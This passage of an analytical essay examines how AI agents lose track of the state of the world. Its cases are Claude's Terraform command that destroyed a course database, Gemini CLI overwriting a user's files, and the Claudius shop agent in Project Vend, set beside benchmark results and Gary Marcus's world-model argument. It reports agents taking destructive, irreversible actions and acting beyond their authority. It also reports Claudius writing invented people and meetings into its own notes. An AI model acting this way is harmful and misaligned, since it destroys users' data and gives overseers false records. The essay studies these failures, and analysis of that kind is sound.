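Claude's argument for running the command was reasonable as long as the state file listed only the duplicates. Claude overlooked that replacing the file changed what the command would do, much as Dennett's R1 overlooked that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb with it.

Grigorev discovered the loss when the platform stopped working, which was too late for feedback to help. A prediction would have helped, and the agent didn't have to make it itself, because Terraform can list the changes a command would make before making them. A list that included the course database would have been a clear warning. Grigorev now reviews every such list and runs the commands himself.

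He blames himself, with some reason. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says Claude wasn't to blame, but that working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the old state file as Claude did.

Sometimes an agent doesn't use available feedback. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises a report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, about Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The agent's command to create a folder failed, but it carried on as if the folder existed and tried to move Gupta's files into it. The moves overwrote all but one of the files. Listing the folder's contents after the first command would have revealed the problem.

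### A shop that lost money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers and ordered supplies, with nothing like a compiler to catch its errors. It could keep notes, because the full history of the shop would not fit in its context window.

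Claudius lost money. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When employees started ordering metal cubes, it quoted prices without researching the costs and sold cubes for less than it had paid. After a customer pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end discount codes, including the 25 per cent employee discount, but it was offering discounts again within days.

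Claudius also lost track of who it was dealing with and what it was. It reported a conversation with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs, and later promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes, which were meant to help it remember what had happened, then described a meeting with security that it had made up. In that meeting, it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to think it was a person as an April Fool's joke.

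Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius did much better in the second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and gave the agent a customer database, better web search and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

The cost display shows how feedback can replace foresight. Selling a cube below cost looks like a success because the customer is pleased, and the loss appears only when someone compares the price with the cost. Showing the two together made the loss easy to notice. However, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions at around the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes.

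A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as Claudius's chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that it used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. In the Bun project, separate copies of Claude were useful reviewers, but each was given a specific change and told to find something wrong with it.

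Even with newer models and better tools, Claudius still overlooked conditions that nobody had mentioned. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and a second agent were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures.

### Information scattered across a computer

Single cases can't show how often agents lose track of things. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) provides figures for 108 realistic computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim work expenses by finding amounts on receipts, tracing orders through email and a bank account, and recovering missing details from an old report. It must also respond to an email that arrives while it is working. A simulated user can answer questions, but only if the agent asks.

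The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. With partial credit counted, it averaged 54.8 per cent, so it must have earned about 43 per cent of the credit on tasks it failed. The paper reports that agents could operate the programs well enough but failed because they dropped constraints from the instructions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped final checks. They had the most trouble when they had to work out or keep track of something not visible on the screen. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

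An agent that completes a fifth of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* must have a 50% horizon well below 1.6 hours on them by METR's measure, much shorter than the horizons METR found on its own tasks. Some of the gap comes from using a screen and mouse, and the two tests covered different models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also reported that abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. But *OSWorld 2.0* leaves relevant facts in old messages and files and changes some of them halfway through, while METR gives its agents what they need in a self-contained task. We would expect this difference in results if agents still find it harder to find and update the relevant facts than to use facts they have been given.

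The scores are from June 2026, so they may understate what newer models can do. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the same tasks and scoring program in August but let its agent run text commands as well as use the screen. Its results therefore can't show how much the models themselves have improved.

### Do these agents lack a world model?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that failures like Claudius's have a common cause, which is that language models lack world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of things in some part of the world. This is narrower than calling anything that predicts the next state a world model, and closer to a well-kept belief state. Traditional software has world models of this kind by design. A chess program, for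 example, stores each piece's position and updates it after each move. Without such representations, Marcus argues, we should expect language models to lose track of things.

Marcus's main example is chess. Language models play the opening reasonably well because their training text contains many examples, but they make illegal moves once the position becomes unfamiliar. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. Marcus also beat Grok 3 at noughts and crosses in four moves after replacing the symbols with y and z, and Grok didn't detect that the game was over. He also cites Claudius's discounts and imaginary blazer.

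These examples show that the models were unreliable, but not that they had no representation of the situation. ChatGPT may have lost track of where the knight was, or it may have had the right position and failed to apply the rule. Giving it a correct diagram before every move would help distinguish the two, because illegal moves should become much rarer if tracking was the problem. Marcus also has to explain cases in which models do keep track, and he accepts Othello-GPT as the one solid example.

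Defenders of language models can reply that later systems have fixed many of the failures he cites. Claudius largely stopped losing money, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, which would be very difficult without tracking the state. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier models on puzzles, causal reasoning and false-belief questions even without writing out its reasoning, so the improvement doesn't come only from letting models make notes.

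Marcus anticipated part of this reply when he wrote that newer models might do better at his version of noughts and crosses but remain vulnerable to the same general problem. That could be true, but the examples that newer models now get right no longer support it, so he needs new failures from those models. *OSWorld 2.0* provides some, since the agents it tested forgot constraints and missed changes to the task. Marcus's theory would be easier to test if he said how rare such failures would have to become before he gave it up.

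Marcus is right that successful agents depend heavily on explicit records outside the model, such as Claudius's stock list and the files and tests in the Bun project. But an explicit record isn't enough. Terraform's state file is the kind of persistent, updatable list he recommends, and Grigorev lost his database because the agent put the wrong state file in place. Somebody still has to make sure the record describes the right part of the world and work out what follows when it changes.

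### Three explanations for a failure

Like a model that recommends walking to the car wash, an agent that does damage may not have known a relevant fact, or may have known it but not used it. The agent may also have considered the fact and acted anyway. A description of what went wrong is rarely enough to tell which of these happened.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
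| The agent did not know | It also gets a direct question about the fact wrong | The onion contract, if the model had never learned of the law |
| It did not bring the knowledge to bear | It answers the question correctly, and a reminder prevents the failure | Using "terraform destroy" after replacing the state file |
| It knew and acted otherwise | Its reasoning mentions the fact, and a reminder changes nothing | The return of the discounts, if the agent remembered its decision |

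The discounts could fit any row. Claudius's decision to end them may have dropped out of its context window, or Claudius may have recorded the decision in its notes and not checked them. It may also have remembered the decision but given in to a customer, which would fit Anthropic's suspicion that training to be helpful made the agent too accommodating. Only the first two would be failures to keep track of the situation or find what was relevant. Anthropic could distinguish the three explanations by checking what was in the context window and repeating the request with a reminder.

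The middle explanation is the most likely one for the deleted database. Claude almost certainly knew in general what the command does, and nothing in Grigorev's account suggests that it meant to delete the platform. But he doesn't report asking it beforehand what the command would remove, so this explanation remains an inference.

An agent can also exceed its authority without making any mistake about the world. When an employee reported thefts from the shop, Claudius offered to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no power to employ anyone. It may or may not have known this. By contrast, Grigorev had seen and allowed the command that his agent used to destroy the database. To show a frame failure, an investigator would need evidence that the agent was wrong about what its action would change, and breaking a rule does not establish that.
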